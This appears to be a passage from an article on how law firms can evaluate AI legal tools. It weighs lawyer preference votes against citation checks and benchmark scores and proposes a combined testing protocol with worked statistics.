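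Looking up a case only shows that it exists. *SG-LegalCite* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whether to cite a case depends on the legal principle the lawyer needs it for, as well as on similar facts. Somebody has to read the relevant part of a real case to find out whether it supports the point. Vals AI's evaluators had reference answers and sources to help them, which voters normally lack.

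A small trial may also contain no invented authorities. If a firm tests system A on 50 tasks, there is a 22% chance that none of its answers will include one. Reliably distinguishing a 3% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 430 answers from each system. Harm flags like those in the Stanford study help only with faults that voters notice.

### Long matters and unusable answers

A pairwise vote produces a winner even when a lawyer could use neither answer. This may be common in long assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best system on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark met every criterion on about a quarter of matters in October 2026, up from about 7% in May. Two systems that each met every criterion on a quarter of matters would both fall short on 56% of matters if their successes were unrelated, and on 75% if they succeeded on the same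 ones.

An answer that falls short can still be useful. In a June test, the best model without added tools met about 83% of the individual criteria, so a lawyer could probably have finished many of its drafts quickly. The share of criteria met is much higher than the share of matters completed because each matter has about 60 criteria on average. A system with an independent 97.7% chance of meeting each criterion would complete only about a quarter of matters. Performance also varies widely between models. In Vals AI's October results, GPT-6.1 Terra completed 1.7% of the matters in a set that Harvey had held back from the public.

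Even these tests end when the system produces its work. A dispute can last for months, during which the other side may respond, a witness may change their story, or the client may run out of money. A memo that lawyers prefer at the start may recommend a strategy that later fails. Most rankings don't include votes from clients or judges, who see the consequences. Lawyers can try to anticipate their reactions, but a client may care more about the cost of a claim than about how elegantly the memo analyses it.

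The lawyers in Vals AI's research study worked without AI, so the scores compare a lawyer alone with an AI product alone. Vals AI suspects that lawyers who use AI will be best at filling the remaining gaps, but did not test this. A suitable trial would randomly assign lawyers to one of two products or to none, give them the same tasks, record their time, and have other lawyers mark the finished work blind.

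Such a trial could rank the systems differently from the votes because a preferred draft may take longer to check or make a lawyer less careful. For example, lawyers might catch 90% of B's invented authorities but only 80% of A's because A's writing is more convincing. Per 1,000 answers, an average of 6 of A's invented authorities and 0.5 of B's would then survive review. A would have twelve times as many as B after review, compared with six times as many before.

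### What accuracy tests leave out

The best argument for preference votes is that fixed standards miss much of what lawyers are good at. Vals AI gave clarity and presentation only 10% of the score, and the lawyers it tested lost marks partly because their answers were brief. A general counsel with five minutes before a board meeting might have preferred those answers, although the JudgmentBench votes suggest that voters would not always choose the shorter one.

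Accuracy tests can also stop distinguishing between good systems. On LegalBench, the top 27 models in October 2026 scored between 84.8% and 88.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Claude Opus 5 to two decimal places. A firm choosing between those two would learn more from its own lawyers' opinions of the models' drafts.

Preference votes are most useful for choosing between answers that are already good enough. A total score that combines accuracy and style does not ensure that an answer meets that standard. When the Australian law firm Allens tests AI models on questions from ten practice areas, 23 senior lawyers give up to five points for substance, three for citations and two for clarity (Allens, 2025). This is a sensible way to see where a model is weak, but an answer that lost every point for citations could still score seven out of ten.

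### How a firm could combine votes with checks

A firm can avoid this by letting lawyers vote only on answers whose citations have passed a check. It would take tasks from its own closed matters, remove confidential details, and run them on the exact versions and settings of the products it plans to buy. If it works in several countries, it needs tasks from each. A librarian or junior lawyer would then check that every authority cited in the answers exists, is still good law and supports the point.

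Next, a lawyer who knows the matter would decide whether each answer meets a minimum standard. The standard could require the right jurisdiction, no missed deadline, and no more than 15 minutes of corrections before a partner could send the answer out. The firm would record every failure. Only answers that passed would go to a wider group of lawyers for a blind vote, so the voters could concentrate on judgment, structure and tone.

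The pass rate has to count in the final decision, or a system could benefit from having its worst answers removed. Suppose system C passes on 90% of tasks and system D on 70%, and lawyers prefer D in 60% of the pairs where both pass. If the failures are unrelated, the results are:

| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Both pass, and lawyers prefer C | 25.2% |
| Both pass, and lawyers prefer D | 37.8% |
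| Only C passes | 27.0% |
| Only D passes | 7.0% |
| Neither passes | 3.0% |

D wins the vote, but C supplies the better usable answer on 52% of tasks, compared with 45% for D.

The firm also needs a limit on invented authorities. A limit of zero in 300 answers would usually reject even system B from the earlier example, which has a rate of 0.5% and so only a 22% chance of producing no inventions. With a limit of three in 300, B would pass about 93% of the time, and A, with its rate of 3%, only about 2% of the time. Checking 300 answers is a lot of work for a small firm, but several firms could share the results, since whether a case exists does not depend on a firm's preferences.

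Lawyers' votes are harder for firms to share than citation checks because votes depend on a firm's own lawyers and clients. Both go out of date when a vendor changes the underlying model. A firm that keeps its tasks and its list of verified authorities can repeat the checks with much less work, then ask its lawyers to vote again on a sample.
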